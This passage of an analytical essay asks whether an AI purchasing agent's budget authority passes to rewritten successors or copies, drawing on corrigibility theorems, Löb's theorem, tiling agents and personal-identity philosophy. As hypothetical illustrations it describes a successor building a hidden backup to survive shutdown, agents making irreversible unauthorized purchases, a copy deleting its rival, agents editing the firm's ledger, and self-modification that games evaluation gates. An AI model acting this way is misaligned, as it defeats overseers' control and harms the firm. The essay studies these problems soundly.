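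So the firm can end an old grant at any time. But the priority of newer commands does not help determine whether the grant covers a changed agent before then.

### Corrigibility and authority can come apart

Suppose the firm's grant limits the budget to the current version of the agent and requires any replacement to apply for its own. The agent builds a replacement with a recursively corrigible goal and hands over its logins, but the replacement never receives this restriction. It orders 30 units of glassware. When the staff tell it to stop, it stops at once, lists everything it has done and accepts a change to its instructions. The replacement meets every condition in Hudson's theorem even though it had no right to place the order.

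Suppose the firm reviews a replacement and the finance director signs a new budget of 60 units, valid until December. The replacement buys only approved supplies and stays within the limit, but it has also set up a hidden backup that would restart it after a shutdown. Nobody has tried to shut it down yet, but it is incorrigible because it is already working against a shutdown. The firm never agreed to the backup and would presumably cancel the budget on finding it, but until then the replacement's purchases, including the glassware, are authorized.

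Perhaps any sensible grant of authority contains an unspoken condition that the agent remain correctable, and firms would be wise to write that condition down. The second replacement would then lose its authority when it built the backup, but only because of a term in the grant that a more careless firm could leave out.

An agent can be corrigible without having authority, or have authority without being corrigible, because corrigibility depends on how the agent would respond to correction, while authority depends on what the principal has done. A theorem about a successor's goals therefore can't establish that the successor may spend the firm's money. Nayebi similarly proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other, by constructing one policy that obeys the shutdown conditions but is harmful on average and another that is beneficial but breaks them.

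Corrigibility does depend on people's authority over the agent. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* refers to correction by "authorised humans", and Holtman's and Hudson's definitions have similar qualifications, so someone must settle who those people are before anyone can tell whether an agent is corrigible. This leaves open what the agent itself is authorised to do. For example, a successor could have precise instructions about whose shutdown commands to obey without any indication of whether it has a budget.

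The kind of agent Potham and Harms describe would narrow the gap in practice. It seeks guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, so after a rewrite it would probably ask whether the budget still applied. The firm would then need a basis for its answer, and the agent would need to know what to do if nobody replied.

### Whether the power to revoke is enough

If a firm can stop its agent at any moment, it could let each successor keep the old budget and step in when something goes wrong. That policy seems reasonable for drafts, price quotes and orders that the firm can cancel.

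Relying on later correction works badly for acts that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent rewrites its planner at 2:00 a.m., spends the 60 units on a nonrefundable order at 2:05, and an employee checks the account at 9:00. The successor may fully accept correction at 9:00, but the money is gone. Hudson acknowledges that an agent which accepts updates can do significant damage before anyone requests one. Carey and Everitt's third condition, that shutdown should do no harm on average, offers some protection, but an agent can meet it and still occasionally cause a loss that nobody can recover. The firm, the developer and the supplier may then disagree about who should pay, and part of that dispute will be whether the agent had authority when it placed the order.

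Nayebi's agent waits for human approval before it acts. Each approval in effect grants authority for that action, so a successor does not need to inherit authority, but a human must decide on every action.

Revocation alone also raises the question of inheritance. Suppose the firm cancels the agent's budget on Tuesday, but the agent made a copy of itself on Monday. The firm needs to know whether the cancellation applies to the copy. Zhu and Wang point out that if a system authorizes each successor separately, descendants can survive a cut to their ancestor's authority. Under their own rules, such a cut invalidates every descendant that depends on that authority. To apply this rule, the firm must already know which permissions came from which.

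### Whether access control can settle it

Another approach is for security engineers to put a separate control layer between the agent and its tools. Surapani and colleagues want that layer to decide whether to allow each tool call, so that a broad login at the start of a session does not authorize every later call.

A check outside the agent does not depend on the successor's good intentions, and it works for agents that no theorem covers. But the control layer still needs a rule for whether authority carries over to a successor. When the rewritten purchasing agent submits an order for 60 units, the order passes checks on the login, the type of goods and the total, and none of these checks covers whether the old budget extends to the new planner. As Zhang and Zhang observe, existing tool policies constrain an agent's actions but do not determine when a grant of authority survives a change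 in the agent.

The control layer can apply a rule about rewrites only if the rewrite is disclosed or detected, and it will evaluate an order incorrectly if the agent has lent its login to an unregistered program. Corrigible agents would presumably be easier to govern because they would have less reason to hide such changes from the people in charge.

Surapani and colleagues hold that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. In the purchasing case, an auditor could trace the order through the login to the firm's original budget and see who gave 100 units to the old agent, but would find no record of anyone making a decision about the new agent.

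## Whether an agent can vouch for its own successor

The old agent might have supplied the missing record itself by inspecting the new planner's code before the switch and leaving the firm a signed note promising that the new version would buy as carefully as the old one. It knew its own program better than anyone at the firm did. But a theorem of logic limits how far an agent that acts only on proof can vouch for a successor that reasons the same way. Some agents also have goals that would lead them to approve a successor the firm would reject.

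Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's side of this problem *robust delegation*. In one sense the agent has all the power because it decides what successor to build, but in another the successor does because it is much more intelligent. If the agent could work through every decision the successor will face, it would not need a successor, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons.

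### Löb's theorem and a 90-unit invoice

Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice only after proving that the payment is safe, meaning that total spending stays within the firm's limit of 100 units. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it. Call the axioms and rules together S, and assume that S includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent has spent 40 units. If it received an invoice for 30 units of glassware, it would prove that 40 + 30 is no more than 100, and pay.

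The agent now builds a successor that also uses S and also pays only after finding a proof, but finds proofs much faster. Switching the successor on is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that it is safe. The natural argument goes:

1. The successor pays an invoice only if S proves that the payment is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So every payment the successor makes is safe.

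The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot establish step 2, even though it relies on S for every payment it makes.

Suppose an invoice arrives for 90 units. The successor should refuse it, because 40 + 90 is 130, and it will refuse unless S proves that 130 is no more than 100. The old agent can easily prove that 130 is more than 100. But to be sure of the refusal, it must also prove that S never proves the opposite, which amounts to proving that S is consistent, or free of contradictions. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the old agent cannot prove that its successor will refuse an invoice that is plainly over the limit.

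Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the difficulty to every statement A. S can prove "if S proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A.

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A", and we add "A is false" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that S does not prove A. S fails to prove A exactly when adding "A is false" to S causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to S leads to a contradiction, S proves A.

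The old agent can therefore trust the successor's verdict on a payment only if S already contains a proof that the payment is safe. It can't get a general assurance about future invoices. The difficulty remains even though real computers are finite. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and computing power.

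### Tiling agents and the ways round

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff brought this obstacle into AI research in a 2013 manuscript, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if its decision method leads it to approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. An agent that demands proof in the straightforward way described above does not tile.

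The mathematician Nik Weaver responded the same year with *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), which describes how the obstacle affects even an agent that only takes advice. Suppose the old agent keeps the payment login and builds an assistant that only searches for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved a complicated payment safe. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, so it learns that a proof exists, but it cannot infer from this that the payment is safe. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

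The designer can fix this with a small change to the payment rule, letting the agent pay when it has proved either that a payment is safe or that S proves it safe. Harder cases remain. For example, the agent might know that S proves each of an endless series of monthly payments safe, yet be unable to prove the single statement that all of them are.

For these cases Weaver adds the term "assertible" to S for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The agent can prove that everything the enlarged system proves is assertible, and the designer lets it act on assertible statements as well as proved ones, but the agent has no general principle that assertible statements are true. Weaver's guarantee that the system never proves that a false arithmetic statement is assertible also assumes that the axioms of S are true, which someone has to judge from outside the system. With either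 repair, the agent may act on the assistant's reports because its designer broadened the payment rule, not because the agent has proved that whatever S proves is true.

A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the first agent must endorse in advance every judgment the second might make. Weaver notes that an agent rewriting its own code faces the same problem, and suggests avoiding it by letting the second agent think but not act. In the purchasing case, the new planner would propose orders with proofs attached, and the old payment code would check the proofs and pay. The agent could then rewrite its planner as often as it liked, but it could never rewrite the payment code.

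Another workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor's. If S gains an axiom stating that everything the original S proves is true, an agent using the enlarged system can vouch for a successor using the original. Designers can stack such axioms, but each successor must have one fewer than its predecessor. An agent that starts with five of them can approve a chain of five successors, the last of which cannot approve any.

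Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent's reasoning falls below a set level. In a third construction, which Weaver offers, each agent must prove that its action will make success assertible some number of times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."), and that number drops by one with each successor. An ordinary whole number would eventually reach zero, so Weaver uses symbols that behave like numbers but can decrease forever, and suggests thinking of the first as some unspecified, very large number. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution. A firm might reasonably question how much it can learn from an assurance that has no definite number of layers.

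Other approaches restrict the environment or the agent. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove certain convenient properties of their environment, such as a particular causal structure. An agent dealing with suppliers and prices has no such proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) restricts the agents instead. They have strong evidence for their beliefs and never believe contradictions, but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem no longer follows, but an agent with less insight into its own reasoning is also less able to vouch for a copy of it.

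More recent work mostly drops the requirement of certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats probabilistic reasoning about one's own reliability as a partial way round the obstacle, and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is much closer to how people trust each other, but the doubt accumulates. If each version has a 99% chance of being sound given that its predecessor was, the chance that the first fifty successors are all sound is only about 60%.

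### Checking the new version with a program

Instead of relying on the old agent's note, the firm could have a separate program inspect the successor, but Nayebi proved that no program can do this for every altered agent. For any program X, someone could alter the purchasing agent to run X in the background and disable its own off switch if X ever finishes. A checker that could always determine whether an altered agent will disable its switch could therefore also determine whether X will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program.

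Nayebi extends the result to protocols in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other. No such protocol can certify every possible agent as safe forever. It may still be possible to prove a particular agent safe, especially one with a simple design, so a developer who wants a guarantee can restrict the kinds of successor allowed.

Nayebi shows that checks over a fixed number of steps can run in a reasonable amount of time, and that a developer can prove to the firm, without revealing an agent's weights, that the agent passed. But an agent that passes a 1,000-step check could disable its off switch on step 1,001. A checker that samples possible runs could also miss a failure that occurs in one run in a billion.

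Judging whether an update is an improvement is similarly difficult. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates, programs that accept or reject each update an agent proposes. It constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate that makes random choices still fails, and hiding the gate's code only makes such an update harder to find.

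A gate can avoid false approvals by accepting only updates that come with a proof of improvement, but it must then reject infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because a human reviewer is not a computable procedure. Human review could therefore help, though people also make mistakes.

A gate can reliably pick out updates that raise the test score when the tests have time limits and the number of candidates is fixed. Moser and colleagues show that the agent can still lose abilities over several rounds of updates. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can do at all has fallen from ten to five. The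 gate correctly accepted each update as raising the test score. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally.

### Which agents preserve their goals

The old agent's note also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals will leave them unchanged depends on its value function, the rule it uses to estimate how well a course of action will turn out (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*).

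A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goals it will have at the time. In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a command that would change its goal to one that gives every outcome the maximum score, and types it. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its current goals, but predicts the future as if its present program will keep making the decisions. A "realistic" agent also uses its current goals, but takes into account that the rewritten program will make the decisions.

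Suppose the purchasing agent earns 0.6 out of a possible 1 point per round for good buying, and each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before. If it carries on forever, its discounted total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6 points. It could instead rewrite its goal to award 1 point per round whatever happens. It would then buy carelessly and earn 0.1 points per round by the original standard.

| Value function | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
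|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that leave its later choices equally good by its original goals. For instance, it may accept faster code. The proof assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect its future behavior, but the results on checking successors show that this is difficult to know.

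Another drawback for the firm is that a realistic agent will resist if its designers gave it the wrong goal and want to change it. Holtman's design made accepting correction part of the goal, so the agent's tendency to protect its goal also protected its acceptance of correction. Without a similar measure, the agent that can most honestly promise a successor with the same goals also opposes correction. If the old planner put too little weight on avoiding unvetted sellers, a realistic agent would preserve that fault and could truthfully report that nothing had changed.

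### Whether an AI would want a successor at all

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that capable AIs may avoid improving themselves because they face the same alignment problem that people do. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better AI. If its goal counts only the clips that it makes itself, giving the new AI an exact copy of that goal would make the two compete for metal.

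The AI could instead have the new system share its training objective, so that both are rewarded for the same clips. But training doesn't always instill the goal that the objective describes. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first paper clip maker might have come to value bending wire, while its successor came to value casting clips in molds. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

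Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align the result. If so, AI progress should level off at around human ability until someone solves alignment, at least to the extent that AIs can influence it. Salib accepts that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself safely, and that running the same system on faster hardware would be less risky. Competition might push AIs to improve themselves against their wishes, but Salib thinks they could coordinate to resist that pressure, perhaps by showing each other their code.

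The argument works best for what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, which judges its successor by its own current goals. A hedonistic agent would accept a successor with different goals if the successor scored well by those goals, and Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward, tends to produce hedonistic agents. Even a realistic agent has no reason to refuse a change that leaves its behavior equally good, such as a faster way to search a supplier list.

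A realistic agent might also find the gamble worthwhile. Suppose staying as it is would be worth 6, an improved successor with the same goals would be worth 20, and a successor with other goals would be worth nothing. The agent should go ahead if the chance of success is above 30%. Salib could reply that a hostile successor might be far worse than nothing. The agent would then need better odds, but it still wouldn't need a solution to alignment.

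AI systems already help build their successors when people tell them to, as Anthropic's figures for Claude show. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that can act on their own preferences. But a firm that wants to keep unreliable successors away from its budget can't currently count on its agent being reluctant to build them.

### What the note is worth to the firm

The old agent cannot prove its successor sound, but that does not cancel the remaining 60 units. The firm had no such proof for the first planner either, and set the budget after looking at last year's orders. Weaver's machine cannot vouch even for its own reasoning, so if a missing proof were enough to end a grant, an agent that had never changed would lose its budget too. A firm that wants a proof can make it a condition of the grant, and other firms can rely on tests.

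A proof would not create authority either. If the old agent proved that the new purchasing program never spends more than 60 units, the proof would also hold for a copy running at a competitor's office, but nobody would think that the copy was authorized to spend the firm's money.

The note could still count as weak evidence that the successor will buy carefully. An old planner that mistook a reseller for an approved supplier would probably make the same mistake when checking its replacement. An agent with hedonistic goals might approve almost anything. If Salib is right, agents that understand the risk will often decline to build a successor, so more of the firm's notes will come from agents that overlooked the risk.

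The firm would do better to ask for the proof itself, if there is one, and run it through a checker that the agent did not write. The agent's trustworthiness would then not matter, which is also why some authorization protocols exclude self-certification. The staff would still have to read the statement the proof establishes and decide whether they want to give 60 units to a program that satisfies it.

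## Whether being the same system settles who may act

Someone at the firm might think proofs are unnecessary. The firm gave the budget to its purchasing agent, and the rewritten program is still its purchasing agent, so it may spend the 60 units. People often reason this way about each other. For example, an employee who takes a weekend course can keep using the same company card afterward.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates two meanings of "the same". One is that a person still exists, and the other is that she is still the sort of person she was. If the employee comes back from her course with a taste for gambling, she is still the woman the firm hired, but the firm may want its card back. The purchasing agent's login and account name are some evidence of whether it is still the firm's agent, but not of whether it still has the buying habits the firm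 had in mind when it set the limit.

What counts as the agent is also unclear. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers, including the model, a copy of it running on particular hardware, and a *thread*, which is a chain of running copies that each take over the conversation from the one before. If the agent is the model, the developer's other customers all have the same agent and could all draw on the firm's budget. If it is the running copy, the firm may be dealing with one agent in New York and another in Texas in a single conversation. If it is the thread, clearing the conversation ends the agent.

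Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity record, its memory and its own code, and treat the language model as a replaceable part. They switched an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and counted it as the same agent because all three carried over, along with its old task numbers. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards. Zhang and Zhang, by contrast, treat the model and its harness together as what a user authorizes, so in their view the same switch changes what the user authorized.

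Both standards are reasonable for their purposes. One lets a firm treat a long-running assistant's records as one agent's history, and the other identifies changes that might invalidate a permission. But a firm that asks whether it still has "the same agent" will get a different answer under each.

### When one becomes two

Copying makes the question harder. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discusses a human version, taken from David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Either the man does not survive, or he survives as one of them or as both.

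Each answer has a problem. He would have survived if just one half had survived, so it is odd to say that he dies because both did. The halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one of the resulting people rather than the other. And those two people could live at opposite ends of the earth, so he can hardly be identical to both.

When one person divides into two, Parfit proposes that we stop asking which of the two is the original. He argues that each has everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that it makes no difference that there are two. He also remarks that nobody expects questions like "Is it the same machine?" to always have an answer.

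Parfit's solution works for survival because neither person's mental life takes anything away from the other's. But two copies that each inherit the full 60 units can together overspend the budget. If only one copy may hold a right, someone has to choose between them, which Parfit's solution avoids.

David Lewis held that when one person splits into two, there were two people all along. Gilmore explains in *Homunculi are people too!* that, on this view, the two share all their stages before the split, like two roads that run together and then fork. Likewise, if somebody copies the agent in June, then the firm gave its budget in March to two agents that shared one set of files. Lewis proposed counting the two people as one before the split, but Parfit pointed out in a 1976 reply that the "one person" is then really two. Lewis's view also doesn't help the firm choose between the agents, because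 both were there when it made the grant.

Under Robert Nozick's theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's *closest continuer*, meaning it continues the original more closely than anything else does on whatever dimensions count. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) illustrates this with the Ship of Theseus. Sailors gradually replace the ship's planks, and someone rebuilds the old planks into a second ship. If materials and structure count equally, the two ships tie, and neither is the original.

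Two exact copies of the purchasing agent would tie, so neither would inherit the budget. That protects the firm's money, but it also means that anyone able to copy the agent, including an outsider, could end its authority without altering it. An engineer could do the same by accidentally starting a backup.

Such a tie-breaking rule also makes one copy's claim depend on what happens to the other. Bernard Williams, quoted in a letter in The New York Review of Books, raised this objection about people, asking how his reason to fear for some future person could depend on whether somebody with a better claim to be him had been killed. This dependence is a puzzle about self-concern for people, but for software it is also a security problem, since a copy that wanted the 60 units might get them by deleting its rival.

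Nozick's answer to ties was that a person could still regard both branches as himself because they come as close to survival as anything available. Parfit thought this might be comforting to believe but wasn't true. Either way, Nozick's answer concerns how someone should feel about the future and doesn't determine how the branches should divide a budget.

Cooper notes that in Nozick's theory, people decide which dimensions of closeness count for a ship, while a person partly decides this for himself. An agent with that freedom could weight the dimensions so that its preferred successor always came out closest, in effect certifying its own choice. For a spending limit, the firm would be wise to treat its agent like the ship, with the firm deciding which dimensions count and how much.

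### Following a feature through a series of changes

Shkrob asks how much anyone can establish before adopting a theory of identity. The framework starts with a map of a system's history, in which points are *states*, such as saved or deployed versions, and arrows are *modifications*, such as retraining, copying or shutting down. A modification need not be reversible.

Each state x has a set C(x) of features that someone has decided to track, such as honesty under pressure. Shkrob calls these features continuations. For a modification f from state x to state y, the relation R_f links each feature at x to any descendants it has at y. If γ is the agent's habit of careful buying, R_f(γ) is the set of features in the new version that count as continuing that habit. This set may be empty or contain one or more features.

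To follow a feature through several modifications, one applies the relations in order. Start with the set L_0 = {γ}. The next set, L_1, contains the descendants of γ after the first modification, L_2 contains the descendants of everything in L_1, and so on. The feature's status depends only on the sizes of these sets:

| Status | Condition | Example | Descendants after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
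| Preserved | Every set has exactly one member | Three rounds of retraining leave the habit in place | 1, 1, 1 |
| Diluted | No set is empty, and at least one has several members | The developer retrains the agent, copies it and deletes one copy | 1, 2, 1 |
| Dead | Some set is empty | The second round of retraining removes the habit | 1, 0, 0 |

A feature is "diluted" if at some point its history stopped leading to a single successor, though both copies may still buy as carefully as ever. A diluted feature can still die if a later change leaves it without descendants, but it can never go back to being preserved. Deleting one copy therefore does not make the other the sole successor in this framework, though it might under Nozick's theory. Death is permanent, since an empty set has no descendants. If later retraining brought careful buying back, Shkrob would treat it as a new entry under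 a revised description of the system.

In Shkrob's worked model, two different series of modifications end at the same state, but the tracked feature survives and splits in two along one route and dies along the other. Shkrob suggests reading that feature as an agent's delegated authority. On that reading, comparing the final program byte by byte with an approved one could not establish whether the modifications followed the authorized route.

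### What structure alone cannot decide

The map shows which features descend from which, but someone still has to decide which descendants inherit. Shkrob calls the rule for deciding this a *recognition criterion*. It classifies each descendant as accepted, refused or undecided. The rule comes from outside the map, and in the purchasing case the firm would supply it.

A criterion is *structural* if it uses only the states, the modifications and the relations between features. "Accept every descendant that has survived two rounds of retraining" is structural, but "Accept the copy whose name comes first in the alphabet" is not, because it depends on arbitrary names.

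The main result concerns symmetries, which are ways of swapping items on the map that leave every structural fact true, including where the history starts and which features need a decision. Shkrob proves that if a symmetry leaves the modification f in place but swaps two descendants of the same feature, d1 and d2, then every structural criterion must give d1 and d2 the same mark. If a criterion marked d1 as accepted and d2 as refused, the swap would have to reverse those marks, although no fact the criterion could use had changed.

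Shkrob's example comes from school algebra. With only the real numbers available, nobody can factor x² + 1 into simpler polynomials. The complex numbers include a number i whose square is −1, and with them

x² + 1 = (x − i)(x + i)

In the framework's terms, moving from the real to the complex numbers is the modification, x² + 1 is the tracked feature, and x − i and x + i are its two descendants.

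Swapping i and −i throughout the complex numbers leaves every real number unchanged and keeps every sum and product correct. For instance, i² = −1 becomes (−i)² = −1, which is also true. So x − i and x + i meet the same structural criteria. Describing one root as "the root with the positive imaginary part" doesn't distinguish them structurally, because it already assumes that i, and not −i, is the positive direction. Mathematicians chose one root to write as i, but they had no algebraic basis for choosing it over the other.

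By contrast, no such swap exists for 1 and −1. The structure distinguishes them because 1 is its own square and −1 is not.

A structural criterion may still accept both descendants or refuse both. But when a symmetry swaps the only two candidates, no structural criterion can meet the further requirement that exactly one of them inherits. Shkrob calls this requirement exclusivity and stresses that it is normative and does not come from the structure.

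The result extends to larger numbers of candidates. If candidates that the symmetries can interchange are grouped together, a structural criterion must accept or reject each group as a whole. It can therefore select exactly one candidate only if some group has a single member. With three identical copies, no group has a single member. With two identical copies and a third that differs, a structural criterion can select the third, but being different does not qualify it to handle money.

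Sometimes even a criterion that uses names cannot satisfy exclusivity. Suppose an old agent held three permissions. Candidates a and b could inherit the first, b and c the second, and a and c the third, and any candidate the firm accepts inherits every permission it is a candidate for. Each candidate could inherit only two of the three permissions, so accepting one candidate leaves a permission without an heir, and accepting two gives some permission two heirs.

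### Two copies of the purchasing agent

The same reasoning applies when someone replaces a purchasing agent with two identical copies. If a map shows both copies descending from the old agent in the same way, with the same features and the same later history, the two can be swapped without changing the map. Nothing about what the copies contain or how they descend is then a basis for giving the 60 units to one and denying them to the other.

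If the developer later retrains only one copy, a map that includes the retraining lacks this symmetry. Shkrob therefore describes the symmetry as a property of the chosen map, not of the models' weights alone. The retraining makes the copies distinguishable, but it doesn't explain why the retrained copy should get or lose the budget.

Shkrob identifies three ways to break a tie. The firm can draw a more detailed map, for example by adding a stress test that one copy passes and the other fails. It can adopt a rule from outside the map, such as giving the budget to the copy it launched under a particular deployment record. Or it can change what there is to decide, by considering only one copy or running only one. Somebody has to decide in each case, and the framework shows where a decision is necessary but not whether it is a good one.

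Shkrob adds that an auditor could later learn from a chronological record that the firm accepted one copy and refused the other, and when. The auditor could not learn that the structure favored the accepted copy, because it didn't. The record would also contain no entry about the agent's honesty. In the model, honesty passes to both copies without anyone's decision, while authority passes to one copy only when somebody accepts that copy. This difference matches two of Shkrob's meanings of "inherit", having a property and being authorized.

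I put more weight on this distinction than on the theorem. Shkrob acknowledges that the theorem follows directly from the definition of a structural criterion, and a manager who chooses between two identical copies by flipping a coin already understands the point without it. The theorem's practical use is to rule out a firm's excuse that closer technical inspection of two perfect copies would have revealed the rightful successor.

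### Limits of the framework

The framework takes the tracked features and the relations between them as given. Someone has to stipulate that the new planner's habits count as descended from the old planner's, and experiments are needed to find out whether retraining preserved careful buying. A coarse map may treat two different habits as one, while a very fine map may count almost every modification as a loss or a split. The firm and the developer could therefore map the same agent differently and reach different conclusions about what survived.

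Shkrob also fixes the recognition criterion for the whole analysis, so he doesn't model a firm that sensibly tightens its standard for later versions after a bad purchase. The relations can't directly express features that work only in combination, either. If the agent buys carefully only while it has both its planner and its list of approved sellers, the person drawing the map must anticipate this and track the pair as one feature.

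The framework also has a gap when agents merge. If engineers combine two agents and two features become one, both old features count as preserved because each has exactly one descendant, even though the difference between them is lost. Shkrob sketches how the framework might handle a successor with several predecessors, but gives no proofs. So if the firm merged a purchasing agent that had 60 units left with another that had 30, the framework does not determine whether the merged agent has 90, 60, 30 or none.

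### Agents that can edit their own tests of identity

All of this assumes that something, even if only the map, stays fixed while the agent changes. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a sufficiently powerful self-modifying system might leave nothing fixed. We can say that a thing has changed, rather than been replaced, only if the change left some part or standard alone. Perrier calls this the *supplement*, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. When the purchasing agent rewrites its planner, its payment code might serve as the supplement. A system that could also rewrite its goals, its model of itself and the tests it uses to recognize itself might have no supplement of its own.

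Perrier expresses this with three operators, which are rules that turn one configuration of a system into another. U updates the system, D labels its parts to distinguish them, and R uses those labels to produce the system's description of itself. The argument depends on whether the order of operations matters. If updating and then labeling gives the same result as labeling and then updating, the update preserves the distinctions the labels mark.

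A small case shows what happens when the order does matter. Suppose a system has two possible configurations, a and b. The operator D multiplies a by 1 and b by 2, and U turns each configuration into the other. Starting from a:

- labeling and then updating gives b
- updating and then labeling gives 2b

The results differ, so U and D do not commute. Perrier proves that the mismatch generally spreads to any self-description the system builds from the labels, unless terms happen to cancel. When it does, the system's description of itself after an update differs from an updated copy of its old one.

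A system has what Perrier calls *unconditional identity* only if there is a feature that U, D and R all preserve, and that some possible configurations have and others lack. The small system has no such feature, because the labels D preserve only the distinction between a and b, and U swaps them. Perrier calls the identity of such a system *supplemental*, because it holds only relative to whatever someone chooses to keep fixed.

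The mathematics doesn't fully support the argument. A light switch fits the small case, with up and down as the configurations and a flip as the update. It has no unconditional identity by Perrier's definition, yet we don't think that flipping a switch replaces it with a new one. We recognize the switch by its place on the wall, which the two-configuration description leaves out. So a description that contains nothing fixed may just be incomplete. The algebra also doesn't distinguish a system that edits its tests of identity from one that only changes a feature the tests measure.

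Perrier accepts that things outside a system can identify it, and says that ordinary software gets its identity over time from version histories, deployment procedures and institutional records. Perrier's strongest conclusions apply only to a class of systems with no such outside reference, and Perrier argues that existing self-improving systems do not belong to that class. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and part of the process that evaluates the rewrites, but leaves some of its structure fixed.

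Suppose the firm keeps a ledger that the purchasing agent cannot edit. It records the program the firm approved in March, the time of the rewrite, and a digital fingerprint of the new files. Even if the agent rewrites its goals, its memories and its idea of what it is, the ledger will still show which program replaced which. The firm avoids Perrier's problem because it never relied on the agent's tests of its own identity.

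Zhao and Zhao's system stores an agent's line of descent, and the authority to continue as that agent, separately from the model running it, so these records outlast changes to the agent. During a move, the old installation must stop before the new one starts, and the system raises a counter so that participating software rejects requests from the old one. In a supervised test, the agent completed five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, with no failed attempts.

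The records are needed partly because an agent cannot reliably identify itself. Zhao and Zhao warn that a fresh session may answer "Who are you?" with the name of its model, its host or its chat account. Even a confident and consistent answer would not establish the agent's identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark for how faithfully agents keep to an assigned identity, but explicitly does not treat this behavior as proof that two running programs are the same party for security purposes.

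Outside records have limits too. If someone copies the agent's files to a second server, both copies carry the same identifier. Zhao and Zhao's safeguards work only on software that complies with them, and they don't cover a detached copy that has its own working credentials. Such a copy might well spend the firm's money, but this would show only that it had the ability to spend, which the firm's ledger doesn't control.

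An agent might also gain the power to edit the ledger. Perrier's worry then becomes practical, because the firm could lose its evidence of which program it approved. The edit would not change which program that was, just as altering a contract in a filing cabinet does not change what the parties agreed. But the firm should stop the payments until it can reconstruct the facts from another source.

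### Whether sameness is even necessary

Being the same system is not enough to give an agent authority. If a firm cancels an agent's budget at noon, the agent is unchanged at 12:01 but may no longer spend anything. Copying an agent can also leave several systems with an equal claim to be the original when the firm meant to authorize only one. Zhu and Wang address this in their protocol by giving every installation its own identity, since someone could install the same files twice or restore them after the firm had revoked their permission.

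A successor also doesn't need to be the same system as its predecessor to have authority to act. When a company's treasurer retires, her replacement can sign checks because the authority belongs to the position. The firm could likewise give the remaining 60 units to a program from another vendor that shares no code, memory or history with the old agent.

Whether a replacement agent inherits authority or needs a new grant depends on how the firm worded the original grant. If the firm gave 100 units to "whichever purchasing agent the firm has in service", a replacement gets what is left of the budget when the firm puts it into service, with no new decision about the money. The replacement inherits under the terms of the grant, so it doesn't have to be the same system as the old agent.

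Whether two systems are the same may still matter for assigning responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. Federal agents then arrive to ask about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network. They need to know which system did what and whether the eighteen count as one agent or many, because a penalty that falls on the wrong one won't deter the one responsible. But identifying the system that acted would not settle whether it had permission.

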